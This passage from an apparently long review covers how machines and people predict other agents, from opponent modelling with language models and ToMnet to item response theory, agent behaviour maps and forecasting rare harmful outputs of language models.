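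OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap between using a belief and inferring one. On 54 decisions from six recorded ten-round matches, it chose the best action 66.7% of the time when it worked from its own estimate of what the opponent expected, and 96.3% of the time when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual belief. The mean squared error of its forecasts also fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Beliefs taken from other matches led to worse choices, so the content of the belief mattered. Xie and colleagues caution that a simple rule could turn a correct belief into a good move, and that this result therefore does not show how the model reasoned.

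Inferring the opponent's belief from the moves was much harder. In 24 other recorded matches, GPT-5.4's estimates of that belief had about twice the error of a constant guess (0.027 versus 0.013). Asking the model to state a belief did not reliably improve its forecasts.

Neither poor arithmetic nor a lack of evidence fully explains GPT-5.4's forecast error. When given the opponent's exact rules, GPT-5.4 calculated the next-move probability to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. A predictor trained beforehand on other matches saw the same moves without the rules, and its forecast error was 0.019, compared with GPT-5.4's 0.059. The moves were therefore informative to an observer with a suitable prior.

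#### Building an explicit model

In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make this inference easier by having a language model build its model of the opponent in stages. After each of the opponent's moves, the language model writes down the reasoning that might have led the opponent from the situation to that move. It turns these guesses into a diagram of which factors influence which decisions, and keeps the factors that come up most often. To predict the next move, it works through the diagram step by step, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

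They tested this on the older model GPT-4o in the number-guessing game, after five practice episodes with each opponent.

| Version | Prediction deviation | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate reasoning steps added | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely used steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of successful reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

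Programs that predicted better also won more often, but not in proportion. The largest improvement in prediction raised the win rate by 15 percentage points, while a much smaller one raised it by 32. Win rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a program predicts.

Cao and colleagues also gave the finished opponent model to a weaker language model, LLaMA-3-8B. With no further training, its prediction deviation fell from 76.1% to 45.8%, and its win rate rose from 7% to 31%. Like GPT-5.4, it benefited from information about the opponent that it had not inferred itself.

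#### Repeated negotiation

Negotiation is harder to model because the moves are sentences. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over the same item for 20 episodes. The seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, and neither was given the other's figure. Although the models could read all their earlier negotiations, their results mostly did not improve from the first five episodes to the last five.

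Liu and colleagues use another language model to read the earlier episodes, summarise the opponent's habits and play the opponent's part, because exact messages recur too rarely for counting to help. The negotiating program drafts five strategies, simulates the rest of the conversation for each and picks the most profitable. Over the episodes, the simulations predicted more accurately which strategy would do best against the real opponent, and the program's results improved.

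Small errors in simulating the opponent can add up. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a strategy is off by at most the sum of the errors at the opponent's remaining turns. If the simulated opponent's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.05 at each of five turns, the estimate can be wrong by up to a quarter of the maximum reward.

When the simulated opponent's predictions are uncertain, it assumes a response that favours the negotiating program. Johanson and Bowling's poker program instead plans for the worst case. Optimism leads the negotiating program to try offers whose outcome it can't predict, and it can use the answers in later episodes. But the model's forecasts are then deliberately biased, so a model that helps a program negotiate is not necessarily the best one for predicting its opponent.

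### Unfamiliar partners

Albrecht and Stone consider modelling essential for cooperation between agents who have no agreed way of communicating or coordinating. Liu and colleagues' second game comes close to this situation. Each of two traders holds 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of another it values at 2.5. The resource one trader values more is the one the other values less, but neither knows the other's values. Their combined holdings are worth 50 before any trade and 150 if each ends up with all of the resource it values more.

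The combined value was highest when both traders simulated each other before making offers. But each trader pursued its own reward, so this is weaker evidence about teammates who share a goal. Xie and colleagues cite a more direct result by Akata and colleagues (2025), who found that prompting a language model to predict its partner's move can improve coordination in repeated games.

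## Can a machine learn in advance how to read unfamiliar agents?

A program can learn to predict an unfamiliar agent faster if it has practised on many others. This is a form of *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. In each round of training, the program sees a little of one agent's behaviour, predicts what that agent will do in a new situation, and adjusts itself after seeing what the agent does. Over many rounds with different agents it acquires a prior, so a few observations may be enough to predict a new agent. The predictor that beat GPT-5.4's forecasts in hide-and-seek had already trained on other matches.

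### The three parts of ToMnet

The founding experiment is Rabinowitz and colleagues' *Machine Theory of Mind*. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. ToMnet consists of three neural networks:

- The *character net* reads the agent's past episodes, each of which is one run in one maze, and condenses them into a short list of numbers that describes the agent.
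- The *mental state net* does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
- The *prediction net* combines both summaries with the current state of the maze. It gives probabilities for the agent's next action, for the objects it will pick up and for the places it will visit.

The researchers trained all three networks together. The penalty for each action forecast was −ln p, where p is the probability ToMnet had assigned to the action the agent took. The training data included neither the agents' reward functions nor labels for the kind of agent. After training, the networks stay fixed, and only the two summaries differ between agents.

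### From random agents to planners

The first agents were the random ones whose next action an observer can forecast with the Dirichlet formula. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents from each population, showing it between zero and ten single actions by each agent. Each ToMnet learned to approximate the formula from these examples alone.

The next agents were planners that each strongly preferred one of four coloured objects and worked out the best route to it through an 11-by-11 grid with a few walls. In one version of the experiment, ToMnet was given a single full trajectory and then had to predict the agent's first action, its chosen object and its route in a new maze. In another, it was given between zero and ten single actions, each from a different maze. Its predictions were better than chance even with no actions, and they improved as the number of actions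 rose.

In a third version, ToMnet saw up to five full trajectories, and a fifth of the planners had a penalty for each step 50 times as large as the others', so they usually took the nearest object. A single trajectory was often enough to tell the two kinds apart. After watching an agent walk a long way to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next maze. After watching an agent take the shortest path to a green object, it mostly predicted that the agent would take whatever was close. The short walk reveals less about the agent's preferences, since an agent that prefers green and one with the larger step penalty could both have taken it.

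### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the third population were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning to visit one location first and then pick up a preferred object. Blind agents had memory but sensed only their own last action and reward. Memoryless agents saw the five-by-five block of squares around them and reacted to that alone. Remembering agents had both sight and memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 others.

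After observing five past episodes of a held-out agent, ToMnet made predictions that fit the agent's type. It predicted that blind agents would keep going until they hit a wall, then turn, that memoryless agents would pick up objects they came across, and that remembering agents would search the interior for the first location. When its character summary could hold only a limited amount of information, ToMnet also sorted the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group followed walls by the left-hand rule and the other by the right-hand rule.

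The researchers measured how much each part of ToMnet contributed by removing it. The table converts the average penalties on held-out agents into probabilities.

| What the prediction net received | Typical probability given to the agent's actual action |
|---|---|
| Only the current state of the maze | 33% |
| Also the current episode so far | 38% |
| Also past episodes, but not the current one | 42% |
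| Both | 48% |
| Both, but with past episodes from some other agent | 18% |

An observer who gave all five actions equal probability would score 20%, so relying on the wrong agent's history was worse than guessing uniformly. Some of the remaining error with both summaries may have come from the agents' randomness.

ToMnet also learned to allow for what an agent could not see. When an agent reached the first location, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would swap places. ToMnet saw the whole maze, but the agent saw only its surroundings. If the swap happened out of the agent's sight, the agent was as likely as without a swap to head back to where it had last seen its favourite object, and ToMnet predicted this. A version trained without any swaps predicted it too. Its main error was predicting that distant swaps would slightly affect the agents' behaviour.

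With extra training, ToMnet could also predict where an agent believed each object to be. This training required the agents to report their beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably won't scale, because observers in the real world rarely get such reports.

### What the few observations cost

ToMnet's forecasts from one or five episodes depend on extensive earlier observation. Training used 32 million examples, in two million batches of 16, for every population except the random agents. The agents trained by reinforcement learning also needed more than 100 million steps of practice before ToMnet had any competent behaviour to observe.

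The held-out agents were also close relatives of the training agents. For each design, the researchers trained 33 networks, kept the 20 that earned the most reward, and divided those at random between training and testing. The 120 training agents were 30 networks in four versions each, with the inputs altered so that each version had a different favourite object. ToMnet's average penalty was 0.72 on new behaviour from the training agents and 0.73 on the held-out ones. It had therefore not just memorised individuals, but these results are weak evidence of how well it would predict agents of a different design.

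Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this question with the random agents. They trained ToMnet on one population, showed it one action by an agent from the same or a different population, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's true action probabilities and ToMnet's forecast. Predictions were best when the populations matched. The table gives the divergence for an observer who uses the exact formula.

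| Population the observer expects | New agent nearly always repeats one action (α = 0.01) | New agent mixes its actions (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly always repeats one action | 0.15 | 2.02 |
| Mixes its actions | 1.33 | 0.12 |

Telling the forecast from the real agent at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 25 actions at a divergence of 0.12, but only one or two at 2.02.

A ToMnet trained on both populations made initial predictions that allowed for either kind of agent, then adjusted them after a few observed actions. More varied training therefore helps, as long as it includes agents similar to the one being predicted.

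### Infants and networks on the same test

Infants also come to unfamiliar agents with expectations. *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-olds with three networks based on ToMnet's design, using six tasks from *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021). The tasks are short silent cartoons of simple shapes moving around a grid. The observer watches eight cartoons in which a shape behaves consistently, then sees an expected and an unexpected ending. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them. For the networks, the study measured surprise by the largest prediction error in any frame.

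In one task, a shape repeatedly went to one of two objects, and then the objects switched places. The infants looked longer when the shape went to the old place, where the other object now was, so they had apparently expected it to go to the same object as before. One network predicted that the shape would return to the old place, and the other two made no clear prediction. The infants' result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), but it replicated a finding from a smaller experiment (p = 0.040).

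Infants and networks both predicted that a shape which had moved efficiently around obstacles would still do so when the obstacles changed. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, predict efficient movement from a shape that had previously wandered. The evidence for this is weaker, because infants did not look significantly longer at the inefficient ending in that task, and the conclusion depends on finding no significant difference between their reactions to the two kinds of shape.

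In four of the six tasks, the infants showed no significant expectation, so an imaginary observer that is never surprised matched the infants better than any of the networks did.

The networks had trained on thousands of cartoons and predicted new ones of the same types very accurately. But the test combined familiar elements in new ways. In training, whenever a cartoon contained two objects, both were right next to the shape. The networks' failure resembles ToMnet's trouble with an unfamiliar population, except that the situations had changed too. Counting examples is not a fair way to compare the networks with infants, who have had eleven months of watching people and whose starting knowledge Stojnić and colleagues attribute partly to evolution.

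Later models did better on the same benchmark. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer that matched infants more closely than the earlier networks, though its errors still revealed weaknesses. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) uses a Bayesian model instead. Stojnić and colleagues point out that such models are hard to apply to raw video, which does not label the agents and objects.

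### Transformers that adapt during play

A *transformer* is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It can take a long record of play as input and respond differently as the record grows, without changes to the network. Researchers call this adapting "in context".

The first reports were encouraging. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-Context Learning* (Jing et al., 2024) presented a method that adapted quickly to unseen opponents and showed that it is equivalent to a form of Bayesian updating. *Opponent Modeling with In-Context Search* (Jing et al., 2024) added planning during play and reported more stable adaptation to opponents that change. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) trained a single model against many generated opponents, and the model learned to exploit unknown ones.

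In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) trained a transformer to play Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against 50 opponents and then tested it against 12 new ones. They made the opponents by distorting an equilibrium strategy in various ways, such as making it call too often. The transformer won more than equilibrium play would have against eight of the new opponents, with an average gain of 0.106 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting). Nearly two-thirds of the total gain came from one wildly aggressive opponent, and the average falls to 0.04 without that opponent.

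Against an opponent that called slightly too often, the transformer did worse than equilibrium play by 0.171 per hand. Caen and colleagues suspect that it bluffed too much against a player who rarely folds. They conclude that the program must learn how to respond to an opponent as well as how to model it accurately. The new opponents were generated the same way as the old ones, so the experiment tested adaptation only within one family. The gains are also averages over 3,000 hands, so they don't show how quickly the program adapted.

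*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much harder test. Two cooks with a limited view share a simulated kitchen and have to deliver the right dishes. Transformers learned from records of play with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, then worked with each of several hand-written partners for 100 episodes. Their scores should have risen over those episodes if they were learning about their partners, but they stayed flat. In familiar kitchens, two standard methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4 points, compared with 7.4 for a cook that acted at random. In new kitchens, they averaged 2.6 and 6.9, compared with 8.0 for the random cook.

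These averages cover a wide range of scores. With the most capable partners, even the random cook scored close to the maximum of 40 in most familiar kitchens, because the partner did the work. With the least capable partners in one kitchen, the two transformers made matters worse, scoring −18.0 and −23.4 while the random cook scored zero.

Larger networks, longer records and a direct view of the partner's actions did not solve the problem. The change of population was not the only cause, since the failures persisted with new partners trained by reinforcement learning. Jing and colleagues conclude that the transformers could not infer the partner's policy. But this doesn't follow from the scores alone, because a cook might recognise its partner and still not know how to help.

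Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that a machine's model of other agents should keep changing with experience rather than be trained once and frozen, because people develop their understanding of others over years of varied contact. Cuzzolin also argues that the machine should start by simulating itself when it meets an unfamiliar agent. This would suit an observer that resembles its targets, but a planner that simulated itself would make poor forecasts of a blind agent that turns only at walls.

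### Borrowing a prior from a language model

An observer can also use a pretrained language model instead of training on a population of agents. Jha and colleagues do this with a system called ROTE. After ROTE observes 20 steps of an agent's behaviour, a language model writes many short Python programs that might have produced that behaviour. ROTE uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that fit the observed steps, allowing for occasional slips by the agent, and then runs the most probable programs to predict what the agent will do next.

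On a grid where agents followed ten hand-written scripts, ROTE predicted their behavior better than a ToMnet-style network trained on about 900 trajectories from those same scripts. It was also better at predicting people acting out the scripts. When a scripted agent moved to a new grid, ROTE reused the programs it had already written. Its accuracy fell but was still higher than that of the other methods. ROTE still depends on the prior training of its language model, but that training was not specific to these agents.

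Most of the evidence on meta-learned observers comes from toy worlds such as small grids, cartoons and six-card poker. ROTE's other test used an agent closer to those people now use. A language model controlled a robot doing chores in a detailed simulation of a home or office, and ROTE predicted which of 19 high-level actions the robot would take next. It did significantly better than all the other methods, including a language model fine-tuned on examples of the robot's behaviour. But the test covered only one choice near the end of each task and left out the details of movement.

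Jha and colleagues also varied how strictly the candidate programs had to follow a fixed set of internal states, as a finite automaton does. The strictest version predicted scripted agents as well as the others did. A looser version predicted people best. In the household, the strictest version did significantly worse than programs with no fixed form.

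## How many test results are needed to predict where an AI model will fail?

Companies that deploy an AI model usually want to predict whether it will succeed, and their evidence is usually a list of test questions marked right or wrong. Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 randomly drawn questions right. Its average score on questions from the same source is then about 90%, give or take two percentage points. But this average doesn't show which questions the model will get wrong, and the test may have missed rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10,000 questions had about a 90% chance of being absent from this test, but it would happen about 100 times in a million questions. Companies therefore need different evidence to predict the average score, the result on one particular task and the rate of a rare failure.

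### Item response theory

An observer can learn more from each answer by taking into account how hard the question was. *Item response theory*, a set of statistical models behind exams such as the SAT, gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question, or *item*, a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. In a common version,

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 succeeds 73% of the time at difficulty 0 and 12% of the time at difficulty 3. With a = 0.2, the chances are 55% and 40%, so even a large gap between ability and difficulty makes little difference. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) points out that such a flat curve implies that some strong models failed the item. One possible cause is a mistake in the answer key.

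Items whose difficulty is close to the model's ability are the most informative. The standard measure of how much information a result gives about θ is a²P(1 − P). For the model of ability 1, this is 0.25 at difficulty 1 but 0.0066 at difficulty 6, where the model almost always fails. One result at difficulty 1 therefore gives as much information as about 38 results at difficulty 6.

After 25 items of difficulty 1, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.4. An observer off by that much would forecast a 65% or 80% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0, instead of 73%. On average, errors of this size make the Brier score only about 3% worse than if the observer knew the ability exactly, so testing the model on more items would hardly improve the forecasts.

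The remaining prediction error may follow a pattern, as the mistakes of the program that fails at long division do. If so, an observer who knew more about each item than its difficulty and discrimination could predict failures more accurately.

### Average scores from 100 questions

To use the formula, an observer has to know a and b for each item, and these estimates come from the results of earlier models. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, gave an early demonstration with language models:

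1. They collected published results for 395 models and used three-quarters of the models to estimate the properties of every item. Their version gives each model several abilities instead of one.
2. They sorted the items into 100 groups with similar properties and picked the most central item from each.
3. For each new model, they looked only at its answers to these 100 items and found the abilities that made those answers most probable.
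4. The formula then gave the model's chance of success on every other item. They averaged these chances and combined them with the actual results to forecast the full score.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, the forecasts were off by about two percentage points on average. In one test with 99 new models, the error exceeded four points for only one, which had an extremely low score.

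Much of the saving is possible because estimating an average doesn't take 14,000 questions. With 100 questions drawn at random, the estimate for a model that scores 60% would be off by about four points on average. About 380 random questions would reduce that error to two points. The method therefore needs about a quarter as many questions as random sampling, and it relies on roughly four million answers from earlier models.

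Like a poker program that trusts its opponent model less when it has little data, Maia Polo and colleagues have to decide how far to trust the formula. If it misdescribes the new model, testing on more items doesn't remove the error. They therefore give the direct results a weight of

λ = B²/(σ²/n + B²)

and the formula's forecast the rest. Here B is the formula's typical error, σ² is the variance of single results and n is the number of items tested. If B is three percentage points and σ² is 0.24, the direct results get 27% of the weight after 100 random items and 79% after 1,000.

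The method works least well for models whose pattern of successes differs from that of earlier models, such as one that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones. When Maia Polo and colleagues tried it on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and programming, its error grew only slightly. It was much more reliable than choosing items by grouping those that the same earlier models had got right. The researchers recommend updating the items and estimates regularly, since a rapid rise in ability could also cause errors.

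### Predicting the result on one task

Item response theory gives a forecast for each item, but only for items that earlier models have already answered. A user with a new question usually has no such record and doesn't know the right answer. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, used earlier models' results to train a program that predicts whether a new model will answer a new question correctly. The program combines a numerical summary of the question's text with the new model's successes and failures on a fixed set of about 100 reference questions.

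The tests used two collections of questions. The first had 37,529 reasoning questions from 22 datasets, and the predictor learned from older OpenAI models and then predicted four versions of GPT-4. The second had 4,285 questions, and the new models came from Anthropic and Meta, which had made none of the earlier models.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tried six systematic methods for choosing the reference questions, based on groups or common factors in the questions' wording, earlier models' results on them, or their estimated difficulty. Questions picked at random generally worked about as well. Prediction accuracy stopped improving at around 100 reference questions.

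They measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and forecasting every success higher than every failure scores 1. The AUC ignores calibration, so an observer who forecast 51% for every success and 49% for every failure would score 1.

On new questions of the same kinds, the predictor did only slightly worse than one trained separately for each new model, which needed about 26,000 of that model's own results for the first collection and 3,000 for the second. In almost every case, the predictor also matched or beat one that ignored the 100 results and relied on earlier models alone.

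The advantage disappeared when the researchers held back whole kinds of task, such as causal reasoning or legal questions. Accuracy generally fell, and no method was consistently best. Sometimes a predictor that ignored either the earlier models or the new model's 100 results did better than one that used both. On arithmetic, a version with random reference questions had an AUC below 0.4, worse than guessing. Even the predictors with thousands of results from the model itself did poorly on some kinds of task.

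Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar tasks. Their results also fit a simpler explanation they mention, that a summary of a question's wording may not capture what makes the question hard. For example, two questions about trains can be worded similarly even though one takes a single subtraction and the other takes a page of algebra.

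### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe each question by the abilities it requires rather than by its wording. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science, and had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education.

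A model's ability on one scale is the demand level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. For instance, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. If the test included many more of the hardest questions, that average would fall below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. Unlike an estimate from item response theory, the ability score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

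To predict individual results, Zhou and colleagues gave a standard machine-learning method the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models on that model's results, and compared each one with two predictors that used the question's text. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more capable models.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
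|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average of word meanings in the text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

All three did well on familiar tasks, but the ratings worked much better on new ones. Their forecasts also stayed well calibrated on new benchmarks, where they were off by about four percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model. A few ratings may be enough, since Zhou and colleagues report similar accuracy with just six.

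Predictions were less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Its AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues partly blame a shortage of very hard questions. If a model passes most questions even at the highest level, the ratings cannot separate its successes from its failures. Newer models are far more capable than o1, so the scales would need higher levels to be as useful for them.

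Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. This figure probably comes from the AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, but an AUC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of predictions are correct.

These predictors also need many more observations than the 100 in Pacchiardi and colleagues' method. On familiar tasks, each learned from about 14,500 graded answers by the model it was meant to predict. In principle, combining the ratings with results from earlier models could reduce this number.

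### Predicting agents without running them

Test results are more expensive for *agents* because agents take many actions in an environment before anyone can mark the outcome. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) predict an agent's success rate without running the agent.

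Researchers recorded 500 trajectories, with 10,388 actions in total, of two models doing household chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. They gave the recorded situations to 100 models and computed the probability that each model would take the recorded action. Each model's coordinates on a map are the logarithms of its probabilities minus their average. Two models are close together if the same actions are relatively probable for both in the same situations.

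Fujikawa and colleagues predicted each model's success rate from its position on the map and the measured success rates of the other 99 models. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The positions all come from ALFWorld, even when the success rates are from a different test.

| Test environment | Model size only | Nearest models on the map | Map and size combined |
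|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (small web tasks) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Average success rate in the last three | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

In ALFWorld, the forecasts were typically off by nine percentage points. The researchers measured each success rate on only 50 tasks, which alone can produce a standard error of up to seven points, so the forecasts may be more accurate than they appear. The map's usefulness varied across other environments. For web tasks, the nearest models predicted success much less accurately than model size did, and adding the map to size didn't improve the predictions.

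The map also helps predict a model's actions. On one ALFWorld task, Gemma4-31B and the ten models the researchers compared it with all succeeded. Four of its five nearest neighbours on the map took the same short route it did, while three of the five models closest in size took longer ones. Across all 100 models, neighbours on the map tended to act alike even after the researchers allowed for size and success rate, though this was clear only in ALFWorld. Beyond about the 30th neighbour, models were no more alike than average.

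For two agents that behave almost identically, the distance on the map, D, approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their trajectories:

divergence ≈ T × D²/2

T is the average number of actions in a trajectory. If T is 20 and D is 0.1, the divergence is 0.1, and an observer would need about 30 trajectories to tell the agents apart at odds of 20 to 1. For less similar agents, the formula is reliable only for ranking pairs by divergence. In a check on eight models, it ranked the pairs almost perfectly but typically overestimated the divergence by a factor of 7.5.

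Changing the harness also shifts an agent's position on the map. On customer-service tasks, adding the shifts from two separate changes roughly predicted the direction and distance of the shift when both changes were made together. The agreement was weaker in ALFWorld, and the experiment predicted positions on the map, not success rates.

The method needs no runs of the new model, but it does need about 5,000 runs of the other 99 models in each test environment. It also requires the probability that the model gives to a specified action, which many companies don't reveal, so Fujikawa and colleagues could include only models with published weights. According to Fujikawa and colleagues, Ge and colleagues (2026) use item response theory to separate the model's ability from the harness's, while Song and colleagues (2026) predict performance from scores on cheaper benchmarks.

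### Forecasting rare failures

None of these methods is designed for a failure that never occurs in testing. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same queries by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

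A language model's answers vary, so a query that the model refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer the next time. Jones and colleagues call a query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. They can estimate p by sampling many answers or, for one specific answer, compute it directly from the model. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure p for every query in the test, and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
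2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the worst one in 100,000.

A straight line on this plot means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose, in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1% each have p of at least one in a million, and the single worst has p of one in 10,000. The factor is then two-thirds.

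| Queries | −ln p for the worst query | Chance that it causes a failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A model can also be likely to fail at scale even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

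Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they computed the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

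A smaller and more realistic test sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such an answer more than half the time. Sampling this way takes far more computing, since 1,000 queries with 100 answers each require 100,000 answers.

One of the extrapolation's two assumptions is that users' queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the sources differ, and people trying to misuse a model will change their queries after seeing what fails.

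The second is that the line stays straight beyond the data. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect this under fairly general conditions, but ten points can't confirm it. Suppose a model fails whenever a query contains a certain phrase, which appears in one query out of 50,000. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including the phrase, and if it doesn't, the ten highest scores won't reflect this failure. The researchers could check their forecasts only on sets of queries they had generated, so it is unknown how well the line holds over billions of queries.

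### Can models predict their own failures?

A model can rate its own chance of success on a task that nobody has rated or marked, but the observer still needs test results to check how accurate those ratings are. By Hoeffding's formula, it takes results from 185 tasks that a model rated at 90% to estimate how often it succeeds on such tasks to within ten percentage points.

An observer can use these results to correct a model's overconfidence, but not its inability to distinguish tasks it will get right from tasks it will get wrong. Suppose two overconfident models each get 70 out of 100 tasks right. The first model's stated confidence is 90% on every task. The observer can correct this to 70%, but the forecast is still the same for every task, with a Brier score of 0.21. The second model's stated confidence is 99% on 60 tasks, of which it gets 57 right, and 80% on the other 40, of which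 it gets 13 right. Correcting these figures to 95% and 32.5% gives a better Brier score of 0.12.

In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, recent models were better calibrated than earlier ones, but on GAIA they had not improved in discrimination. The models rated their confidence after finishing the work, so the ratings could help a user decide whether to check an answer but not whether to assign the task.

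Other methods estimate a model's uncertainty without asking it for a rating. In the supplement to the 2026 journal version of their paper, Zhou and colleagues describe some that use *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely a model's probability is spread over answers with different meanings. The entropy is zero if all the probability is on one meaning, and 1.03 if it is split 50%, 30% and 20% between three. High entropy suggests that the model may be wrong, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. Zhou and colleagues add that these methods need access to the model's internals or output probabilities, and that many take a lot of computation.

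## How well do people learn to predict a machine's actions?

People predict a machine's actions mostly with the skills they use to predict each other, such as working out what someone wants or noticing what they usually do. They seldom have a statistical model of the machine.

### Inferring a goal from a few paths

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people infer goals as a Bayesian program would, by assuming that an agent usually takes an efficient route to whatever it wants. In the last of its three experiments, 23 people watched animations of "aliens" crossing a grid to a marked goal. Some aliens took the shortest route, while others made a detour through the same spot on every trip, as if they had an errand there. Viewers saw four example paths for each alien, one at a time, and the earlier paths stayed on the screen. After each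 path, they saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through a possible errand spot, and rated which the alien was more likely to take.

The viewers' ratings depended on how easily they could explain a turn without an errand. A turn around a wall did not lead them to expect an errand, because any alien heading for the goal would have made the same turn. A long detour was stronger evidence of an errand than a short one, and repeated detours through the same spot were stronger still.

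Bayes' rule produces the same pattern. Suppose an alien with an errand makes the detour 90% of the time and an alien without one makes it 10% of the time, and the odds against an errand start at 100 to 1. Each detour multiplies the odds in favour of an errand by nine. The probability of an errand is then 8% after one detour, 45% after two and 88% after three.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the predictions of several models. The correlation was 0.96 for a model that allowed for one stop on the way, and −0.03 for a model with a single fixed goal, which always predicted the direct route. Models in which the alien could change its goal at any time reached only 0.54. These models treated each detour as a change of goal, so they predicted more changes of goal rather than a repeat of the same detour.

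These correlations measure how well the models matched people, not how accurate people were. The researchers designed the aliens' paths, so there was no correct answer about what an alien would do next. They also told the viewers that the aliens were intelligent. The experiment therefore shows that people can generalise from a few paths when they assume an agent has a goal, but it doesn't show that this assumption would work for a particular machine.

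### Weighing costs and rewards together

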